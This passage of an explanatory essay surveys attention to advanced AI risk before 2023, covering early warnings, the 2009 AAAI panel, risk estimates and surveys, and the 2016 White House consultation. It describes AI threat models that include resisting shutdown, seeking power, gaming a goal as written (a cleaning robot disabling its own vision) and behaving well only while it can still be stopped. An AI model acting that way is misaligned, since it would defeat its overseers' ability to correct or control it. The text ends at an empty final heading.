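# Government and AI developer attention to advanced AI risk before 2023

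## What counts as attention to advanced AI risk

Advanced AI risk is the risk of catastrophe from AI systems at least as capable as people, mainly because people could lose control of them. A small number of researchers wrote about it for decades before it became widely discussed in public in 2023. Over the same years, governments, public bodies and AI developers published a good deal about AI, and some of it touched on this risk. How much attention they gave it before 2023 depends on what counts as attention, since a sentence in a report is very different from a law.

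Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. It appears as "General AI" in some official texts of the period. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) uses a slightly wider definition, under which a system is aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person, some institution or humanity as a whole. When reading old documents, the age of the word matters more than this difference, because researchers began work on the problem in the early 2000s but settled on the name more than ten years later. A search for "alignment" in a text from 2005 will therefore find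 nothing, even where the author had the idea in mind.

An AI system could escape human control without being malicious. Bostrom's best-known illustration, which Burden retells, is a superintelligent system whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make more by turning the whole Earth into a paperclip factory, and it has a reason to stop its overseers before they can interfere. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised the point in 2008, arguing that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to seek self-preservation and more resources because both help it achieve that goal.

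An off switch does not obviously solve this. Burden describes an analysis by Nate Soares and colleagues of what happens when designers assign a value to the system being switched off. The system resists shutdown if the value is too low, and behaves in ways that force people to press the button if it is too high. If designers make the system indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and then force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Burden also points to a weakness in the whole argument, which assumes that an advanced system maximises a numerical measure of success. Humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, and whether advanced AI would is an open question.

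### Early warnings, 1951 to 2005

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He presented the argument to listeners of The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the belief that people necessarily control the machines they make, and explained how they could lose control. He cited a draughts program that learned from its own record of games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Because such a machine works faster than its owner can follow, the damage may be irreversible by the time he understands what it is doing. Wiener therefore wanted people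 to be sure, before starting, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added the step that later writers relied on most. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. People can take the risk seriously and still want faster development, as some AI companies later did.

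Organisations came much later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By its own account, it originally aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky turned to the problem of aligning such AI between 2000 and 2003. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, to study what it described as "big-picture questions for human civilization". Its seed money was a small part of James Martin's gift of over £70 million to the university, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

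### Where the risk borders on other concerns

Most official writing on AI before 2023 dealt with present harms, autonomous weapons or job loss rather than advanced AI risk. Present harms, such as bias, loss of privacy, accidents and disinformation, come from systems already in use. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. Job loss follows when machines do paid work more cheaply than people. All of these can be serious, but none requires a machine that is as capable as a person or has escaped human control. The boundary between these topics and advanced AI risk is not always clear, and Wiener and Good between them provide a hard case for each topic.

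A government paper about accidents caused by a badly specified goal is about present harms, unless it also discusses what the same fault would do in a far more capable system. In that case it counts as attention to advanced AI risk. Wiener imagined an accident of this kind, in which a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity and unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Alignment researchers worry about the same fault, but here it bankrupts only one man, and the machine could be as simple as a production schedule.

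Weapons are harder to classify. Wiener also thought it likely that learning machines would come to control the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules even if the country did not survive. This case involves catastrophe and loss of control but not general capability, since the machine need only be good at one game. On a strict reading, it is therefore a weapons problem. Wiener's article as a whole still belongs with the warnings about advanced AI, because he drew a general lesson from the case and went on to say that human dominance over machines becomes less secure as they grow more capable.

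Good wrote that the human race might become "redundant", which suggests unemployment to a modern reader. In context the word means more than that, because Good had just said that an ultraintelligent machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and he offered redundancy as the opposite possibility. His sentence is about the fate of the species, which a ministry's forecast of how many clerks will lose their jobs does not address.

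Researchers in the field made similar distinctions. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the Microsoft computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out eighteen topics for a long-running programme at Stanford University, with separate headings for economics, warfare, criminal uses and loss of control.

### Five kinds of attention

An institution can attend to the risk in ways that cost it very different amounts.

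| Kind | What the institution does | What it may still not have done |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Names the risk in a text without judging it | Looked into whether the risk is real |
| Assessment | Examines the risk and states a judgement of it | Spent anything on it |
| Resources | Assigns money, staff or an office to it | Changed its own conduct |
| Commitment | Undertakes in public to act or refrain, where no court or regulator can enforce the promise | Accepted a penalty for breaking its word |
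| Binding rule | Creates a legal duty backed by enforcement | Judged how likely the risk is |

The rows run roughly from the least to the most demanding kind of attention, but one kind doesn't necessarily lead to the next or depend on the one before. A drafter may mention a risk only for completeness, and nobody may return to it. An assessment that finds the risk remote is a reason to spend nothing on it. Funding can also come without a prior assessment. According to Asterisk, Bostrom got his institute by pitching to Oxford's development office, and institute lore adds that he happened to sit next to Martin at a donors' dinner. A funder who pays others to study a danger has promised nothing about its own behaviour, and a company's promise may not outlast the managers who made it.

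Even a binding rule may not be evidence of attention to advanced AI risk. A legislature might require testing for all powerful software because it is worried about bias and crashes. That law might one day restrain an advanced system, but it is evidence of attention to advanced AI risk only if there is some sign that the lawmakers had such systems in mind.

An assessment that dismisses the risk counts as attention, because the institution put people on the question and published an answer that others can check against later events. If only worried conclusions counted, "attention" would mean agreement with alignment researchers, and comparing what institutions did with what those researchers asked for would be circular. Attention and concern must be kept separate because an institution can study a danger carefully and be reassured. Whether it was right to be reassured depends on its reasons.

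### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, is a test case for these distinctions. In 2008 Horvitz, then its president, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including prominent mainstream AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

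The panel's brief explicitly covered advanced AI risk. Members were to consider the prospect of machines reaching or surpassing human-level abilities, and to review and respond to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The brief cited Good on the intelligence explosion. Members were also to consider whether research guidelines, or policies constraining the behavior of autonomous systems, would be worthwhile.

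Three subgroups worked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar, in California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. The first covered popular fears, the pace of progress, and control. The second covered nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse. The third covered ethics and law, including who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen. The choice of Asilomar was partly symbolic, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

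The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), limited the parallel in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They pointed out that the biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists openly found a little disappointing. They reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (a point at which machines drive change too fast to follow) and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The control subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and directing attention to shorter-term challenges.

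Members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. This was slightly odd, since the group also recommended outreach about its low likelihood.

As an assessment, the report lacks a probability and a time frame, and apart from the remarks on slow progress it contains little to explain why the panel was sceptical. The subgroup wanted scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort" in their field, but the chairs did not set out that rationale. They called the report interim and said the final one had yet to appear. Three years later, a Springer collection reprinted the interim version as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012).

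Panel members presented highlights at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009. Ten days later, The New York Times (2009) ran a story about the study under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, which gave the misleading impression that the panel had raised an alarm.

Of the five kinds of attention, the panel's work counts as a mention and an assessment, and the assessment was largely dismissive. Its members gave their time, but they spent it making the assessment, and counting it again as resources would credit every committee twice. In the panel's report, AAAI assigned no continuing money or staff to loss of control. The recommendations were advice to others rather than commitments, and a learned society cannot make binding rules. AAAI was also neither a government nor a developer, so the case is limited evidence about either. It is better evidence of what leading AI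 researchers, the people governments would naturally have asked, thought in 2009.

About five years later, Selman recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. By then, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of trying, helped by neural networks that many researchers had given up on. There was still no consensus on what to do. Horvitz later proposed the Stanford programme, which included loss of control among its topics. He wrote that anxieties about this needed to be addressed "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might calm them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or else help to make those outcomes less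 likely.

### Four technical dates

After that, the kind of AGI that officials and companies could reasonably picture when they wrote about it changed quickly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. The result was striking, though AlphaGo could only play Go.

The next developments were in language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, OpenAI, a San Francisco AI developer, announced GPT-2 in 2019 and at first withheld the full model. GPT-3 followed in 2020. Earlier language models had mostly needed separate training for each task, but GPT-3 could add numbers, summarise a text, answer questions or write an essay using only the instructions and examples a user typed in. Burden considered models of this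 type the first to approach true general-purpose systems, but noted that they still reasoned inconsistently.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational system built on a successor to GPT-3, on 30 November 2022. Nearly everything governments published about AI before 2023 therefore came from people who had never used it.

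## How urgent alignment researchers said the risk was

Alignment researchers who called the risk urgent could mean that catastrophe was probable, that it was near, that too few people were working to prevent it, or that someone had to take a particular step. They did not always hold all four views. A researcher who gave catastrophe a 5% chance over fifty years might call the problem urgent because so few people worked on it. Another might think disaster nearly certain but ask nothing of governments, expecting nothing useful from them.

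### Three arguments for concern

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted an influential early statement as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He thought the greatest danger was that people conclude too early that they understand AI. They picture an artificial mind as a human one, although two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person differs from a petunia. Researchers could therefore build a working system without understanding it deeply, and trust it to be friendly only because they hoped it would be. He thought their ignorance would be deadly only if they didn't recognize it.

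Testing might not reveal the mistake. Yudkowsky retold a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network that US Army researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed their tests but failed at the Pentagon. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. When an AI grows far more capable than its makers, its circumstances change much more than the network's did. While it is weak, it may be able to satisfy its goal only by doing what its makers intended. Once it is powerful, it may have other ways, and by then they cannot modify it without its consent.

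Yudkowsky also thought an AI could improve quickly. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built slowly, layer by layer, until the reaction sustained itself on 2 December 1942. If each self-improvement in an AI triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it grows. Slow progress in AI research is therefore poor evidence that an AI, once built, will improve slowly. The comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not where the threshold lies, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no precise theory for calculating it. He still considered sharp jumps likely, but gave no date and no probability of catastrophe. He thought the subject was so neglected that in January 2006 he could find no major works on it to cite.

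Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reduced the chapter's argument to three steps. First, greater intelligence does not by itself bring better goals, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Second, a trivial goal, such as counting the digits of pi, is much easier to program than human flourishing. The third step is Omohundro's point that a superintelligent system seeking resources might cover the planet with mines and power plants until nothing could live there.

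Giving an AI system a modest goal does not obviously make it safer. In a variant of the paperclip example that Burden retells, designers ask a system to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down safely. The system can never be completely certain of its count, so it has a reason to turn the Earth into a machine for recounting them.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith noted in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claimed only that any goal could in principle accompany more or less any level of intelligence. Intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice. Carlsmith himself did not expect intelligent systems to converge on good goals merely because those goals were right; a program built to lose at chess, for example, does not start trying to win as it gets more intelligent.

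Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI researchers define success wrongly. He wrote that they usually give a machine a fixed objective and make it as good as possible at achieving it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will be incomplete. A more capable machine pursues the incomplete objective more effectively, so the danger grows as the field succeeds by its own standard. Russell wanted machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour, because such machines would have a reason to accept correction.

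Russell argued that the risk deserved attention even if superhuman AI was decades away. He estimated that it would arrive in about eighty years, which he called more conservative than the typical researcher's estimate. He asked whether anyone would think it too soon to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069.

### When advanced AI might arrive

The most detailed forecast of the period came from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that funded much alignment research. She forecast "transformative AI", software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, she quantified that impact as the economy growing ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

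Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report started from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. She used these to guess how large a transformative model would have to be, then used measured trends in how models improve with size to estimate the data and computing power needed to train it. The forecast date for such a model depended on when somebody could afford to train it, and her median was about 2050.

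Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She had earlier assumed that a transformative system would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science, but now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI assistants that made them ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

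Readers of Cotra's update found two weaknesses. The first was that research also depends on computing power, so replacing human researchers would not make experiments run faster. The second was that her forecast left out any deliberate slowdown. One reader argued that if regulation delayed progress by twenty years, she would have omitted one of the most important factors. Cotra expected her estimates to keep changing. Her median of 2040 was a forecast of when the technology would arrive, and estimating the risk of catastrophe from it also requires a view about whether the technology will be safe.

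### How probable catastrophe seemed

Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems were to permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and broke the question into six premises. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The table gives his 2021 estimates.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold |
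|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
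| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the rows gives about 5%. Raising only the two 40% figures to 60% would more than double the result, to about 12%. Carlsmith described his figures as unstable and asked readers to hold them very lightly. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

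The fifth premise is partly a forecast about governments. Carlsmith thought that serious incidents might lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even large-scale bans. He cited nuclear power, which several countries cut back after accidents, and human cloning, which people have largely avoided for ethical reasons. These responses could still fail if AI advanced faster than institutions could react, cautious developers fell behind careless ones, or systems behaved well for as long as people could still stop them. A low estimate therefore partly reflects confidence that somebody will act. McAleese points out that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), about 10% for this century, also assumes a significant effort to reduce the risk.

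In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

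Forty-four people replied, about 38% of those asked. The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were roughly 30% and 40%. One respondent put both chances at about 2%, while another gave 98% and 96%. The questions specified no time frame, so the answers are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's figure for 2070. One respondent also noted that a future "drastically" worse than it could have been might still be very good. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and no respondent listed DeepMind as an affiliation.

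The results surprised Bensinger. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group did. A separate survey in August 2020 received answers from 75 of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI was 10%, and their mean was 23%. In both surveys a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean well above the median.

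### Yudkowsky and his critics in 2022

Yudkowsky became the best-known voice of that minority. On April Fools' Day 2022 he published *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy*, though he meant the argument seriously. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that researchers should try to improve the odds of survival slightly without expecting to succeed.

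He gave his reasons in June, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Scientists normally learn by failing and trying again, he argued, but failing with a system that can kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. Developers could not simply agree not to build such a system, because knowledge and computing power would keep spreading until somebody else built it. He also argued that training a system to behave well does not determine which goals it acquires internally.

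Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, replied the same month in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that they might arrive soon, and that there might be no consensus about the danger until it was already serious. He also accepted that developers might have to succeed the first time they built a system that could overpower everyone, but he thought Yudkowsky had confused this with being unable to learn from earlier failures. Christiano thought developers could learn from many failures with weaker systems first, and he expected those systems to help with alignment research. He found Yudkowsky's confidence out of proportion to his arguments.

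Their disagreement depends largely on how much people can learn from systems too weak to be dangerous. If weak and strong systems fail in similar ways, experiments are informative and governments have time to respond to accidents. If a system behaves differently once it could win a conflict, good results from earlier tests may be misleading, as they were with the tank photographs.

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, objected to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent with its own plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that companies would develop it as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. Together, the services could do anything an AGI could do, including AI research, without any one of them pursuing long-term goals. Drexler did not think this made AI safe, since people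 could misuse the services or build agents from them. But in his account, the catastrophe Yudkowsky described depended on one possible design choice among several. Carlsmith's 80% for the second premise leaves room for a view like Drexler's, because it implies a 20% chance that nobody has a strong incentive to build planning agents.

### What other AI researchers thought

Most alignment researchers chose the field because they worry about the risk, so their estimates of it are likely to be higher than those of others in AI. Four surveys between 2014 and 2022 covered a wider group.

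| Survey | Replies | Result on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | 170 of about 550 | Mean 18% chance of existential catastrophe from human-level AI |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | Median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 of 4,271 | Median 5% on the same question, 10% on a question about loss of control |
| Language-technology researchers, 2022 | 327 of about 6,300 | 36% agreed that an AI catastrophe this century was plausible |

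Vincent Müller and Bostrom drew part of their sample from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, whose participants were already interested in the subject. Their respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2040, and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years after that.

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace co-founded, instead surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Under its stricter definition, machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance of this happening within roughly half a century, and those in 2022 gave a 50% chance of it by 2059. Assuming such machines existed, they then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad"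 (for example, human extinction). The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" in both years.

In 2022 AI Impacts also asked one group how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and another group how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The first group's median was 5% and the second's was 10%. These forecasts cannot both be right, because losing control is only one way AI might cause that outcome. The groups were small, and respondents may take a danger more seriously when it is described in more detail, so a difference between 5% and 10% in such surveys carries little information.

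AI Impacts ran a larger round in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The criticisms of it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also apply to the earlier rounds. One researcher ignored her invitation because she does not usually do extra work for strangers, and she suspected that the people who did answer were more junior or keener to make their views known. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. Knowing how to build AI systems also does not make someone an expert in forecasting their effects decades ahead.

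Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. About a third of respondents agreed, but someone can find an event plausible and still give it a 1% chance. The question also covered a limited military system that started a war by mistake, which would be a weapons problem rather than advanced AI risk. Only about one in twenty of the target group answered.

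The median respondents in these surveys gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which makes it hard to defend the AAAI panel's 2009 view that only people outside AI worried about the risk. But the surveys do not show that most AI researchers shared the alignment community's alarm.

### What researchers asked governments to do

The requests made to governments were mild compared with the arguments about the risk. Most were for governments to pay for research, watch the technology more closely, or hire people who understood it, as were the submissions that several groups sent to the White House in 2016. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic asked governments to measure for themselves what AI systems could do and how people were using them, so that officials would not have to rely on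 companies for the information.

*Future Proof* (2021), a report that Ord and others wrote for the British government, recommended better forecasting of AI progress and more technical experts in the civil service. It proposed one firm limit, keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would have restricted a use of AI but not its development.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) supposed that superintelligence was coming, which they called speculative, and asked which considerations should then carry extra weight in long-term policy. Their list included safety, the ability to stabilise the world if the technology made that necessary, and rapid progress, because delay would postpone very large benefits. The paper offers criteria for judging policies but does not propose a specific policy for a government to introduce.

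Proposals to restrict development itself were rare. Some people in the field expected extinction, but many of them had doubts about how governments would handle the problem if they took it up.

### The argument over seeking government attention

Alignment researchers were already arguing in 2003 about whether safe AI required regulation. In its guidelines on friendly AI, the Singularity Institute predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It also considered regulation unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the researchers best able to make AI safe. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. He thought that safe AI depended on the political process.

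Yudkowsky responded by asking for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He claimed that no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that his own case for regulation rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without it, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate. This did not meet the challenge, but the challenge was demanding, since a government can prepare for a danger before it knows which law to pass. The 2021 requests for monitoring and expertise make most sense as preparation of this kind, because they would have given officials some of the knowledge needed to write a rule.

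In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky argued more fully against relying on politics. He suggested that a law could, for example, require researchers to report publicly how they planned to keep their systems friendly, or penalize those whose systems caused damage. He argued that such laws would work if most developers obeyed and the rest could do only limited harm, but not if the first superintelligent machine determined the outcome for everyone, because a single disobedient developer could then cause disaster. He added that political movements take decades and usually fail. Raising a hundred million dollars for technical research would be hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than bringing about global political change.

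Even so, interest in persuasion continued. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong, listed raising awareness of safety concerns among the strategies under discussion, along with forming a dedicated team to build friendly AI and researching how to confine an AGI. But raising awareness in a defence ministry is different from raising it among AI researchers, because an official who hears that AGI could overpower every rival may conclude that his country should build it first.

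In 2022, a reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raised that worry again, arguing that governments would have strong incentives to acquire AGI, as they had with nuclear weapons, and little reason to hold back. The reader also doubted that a warning would come in time, because people tend to play down each advance once they are used to it, and AI might offer no equivalent of Hiroshima, which showed the world what nuclear weapons could do while very few existed. The reader expected AI to have become a partisan issue by the time it affected everyday life.

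Another reader thought governments would very probably try to regulate AI, though this reader was pessimistic about heavy-handed regulation. AI depends on advanced chips, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. States had confined over half of the world's population to their homes in 2020, and had long restricted nuclear power and human genetic engineering. Bertrand Russell had once believed that only a world government could stop nations from developing and using nuclear weapons, but this had not proved true.

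McAleese guessed that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk from asteroids and other natural dangers. The effect of delay is less clear for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. All these numbers are guesses, but the calculation gives someone with a high estimate of AI risk a reason to at least consider slowing down.

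Grace made that case to her colleagues on 22 December 2022, in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She thought that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the option of building it more slowly without much thought. She pointed out that societies already forgo valuable technologies, and she thought talk of an arms race made little sense if the winner was likely to die with everyone else. Several of the measures she suggested didn't require government action. For example, researchers could start by declining to do the work they considered most dangerous.

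## The 2016 White House report and the argument for waiting

In 2016 alignment researchers had a chance to put their case to the United States government. On 3 May Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced four public workshops on artificial intelligence. Fortune's report on the announcement (2016) mentioned lost jobs and autonomous weapons as dangers. The White House also set up a subcommittee of officials from across the government. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), its task was to follow advances and "technology milestones" in AI at home and abroad, and to help coordinate federal work.

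The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published the subcommittee's findings in October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report contains a direct judgement on advanced AI risk and an argument for leaving most of the problem until later.

### The workshops and the call for comments

The organisers ended up holding five workshops between late May and early July, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, opened the first one, in Seattle. He argued that there was ample time to deal with AGI later and that current work should focus on issues such as jobs and privacy. Conn (2016) reported in *The White House Considers the Future of AI* that many speakers also put short-term concerns first. When an audience member asked about this, Etzioni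 added that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it became more complex.

The workshop on safety and control took place on 28 June at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, announced 17 technical experts. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) explained the problem with the example of a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) also lists a technical meeting the day before. Its speakers included Horvitz, Dario Amodei of Google, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology.

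According to notes taken on both days by an attendee who worried about advanced AI, Horvitz called superintelligence the elephant in the room and said scientists would have to engage with people's concerns about it, which amused the audience. Amodei described the long-term dangers as extreme versions of the accidents that current systems might cause. He thought it was too early to work on those dangers directly, and that anyone who wanted to should start with the safety of current systems. On one panel about what the government could do, nobody was willing to say that it should regulate the design of AI. The attendee had expected opinion to be more divided and was surprised that almost nobody took long-term safety seriously.

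Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from that month which the Council later quoted at length. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster. If its designers reward it for finding no mess, it might disable its vision. It might throw out a phone with the sweet wrappers, because asking people about every object takes too much of their time. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Habits it learned in a factory might also be dangerous in an office.

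Several of these faults are small versions of the ones alignment researchers feared. A robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing dirt satisfies its goal as written rather than as intended, much like Bostrom's paperclip maker. The Council described these faults as the problem of giving machines common sense and did not connect them with the report's passage on superintelligence.

On 27 June, officials asked for written comments on eleven topics, the third of which was "the safety and control issues for AI", and said they would not consider answers of more than 2,000 words. They received 161 responses, which Felten and Lyons (2016) released on 6 September.

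### What the submissions asked for

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, dismissed the risk. In a submission that the Office of Science and Technology Policy published, Tim Day of the Chamber wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient and develop a will of their own. He considered this a basic misunderstanding, because AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". He wanted the government to release good data and support basic research on safety and bias, and warned against broad regulation.

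Nate Soares of MIRI had already rejected the idea that Day was attacking. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints part of his submission, in which he wrote that researchers worry a system may pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differ from the intended ones. He said their worries have little to do with machines becoming conscious and rebelling. A machine can pursue the wrong goals while staying within the parameters people gave it, so the Chamber's argument does not address the concern.

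AAAI, the society whose panel had played down the risk in 2009, was still sceptical. Stephen Smith wrote on its behalf that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligent AI as Bostrom described it, and that false perceptions of a threat should not hold back research. But he also called research on safer methods urgent and wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. He pointed to financial markets, where traders were already racing to make decisions as fast as possible, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them.

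Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, asked for research on four problems that he called "shovel ready":

- keeping a system's behaviour on track when human feedback is rare
- removing its incentive to resist interruption
- preventing it from taking its objective too literally
- working out what people want from their behaviour, even when they are not perfectly rational

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that AI systems would need to understand and share their users' values "over the very long term". He suggested that public funding could help researchers address this early rather than after something had gone wrong.

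None of the alignment researchers in MIRI's selection asked for a law. Soares recommended against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI and the technology could do so much good in the meantime. He preferred incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race each other. MIRI and the Chamber of Commerce therefore gave the White House much the same advice on regulation, and AAAI's suggested speed limits were more restrictive than anything Soares proposed. Manuel Beltran of Boeing made one of the gloomiest remarks about AGI, saying it had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

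### What the report concluded

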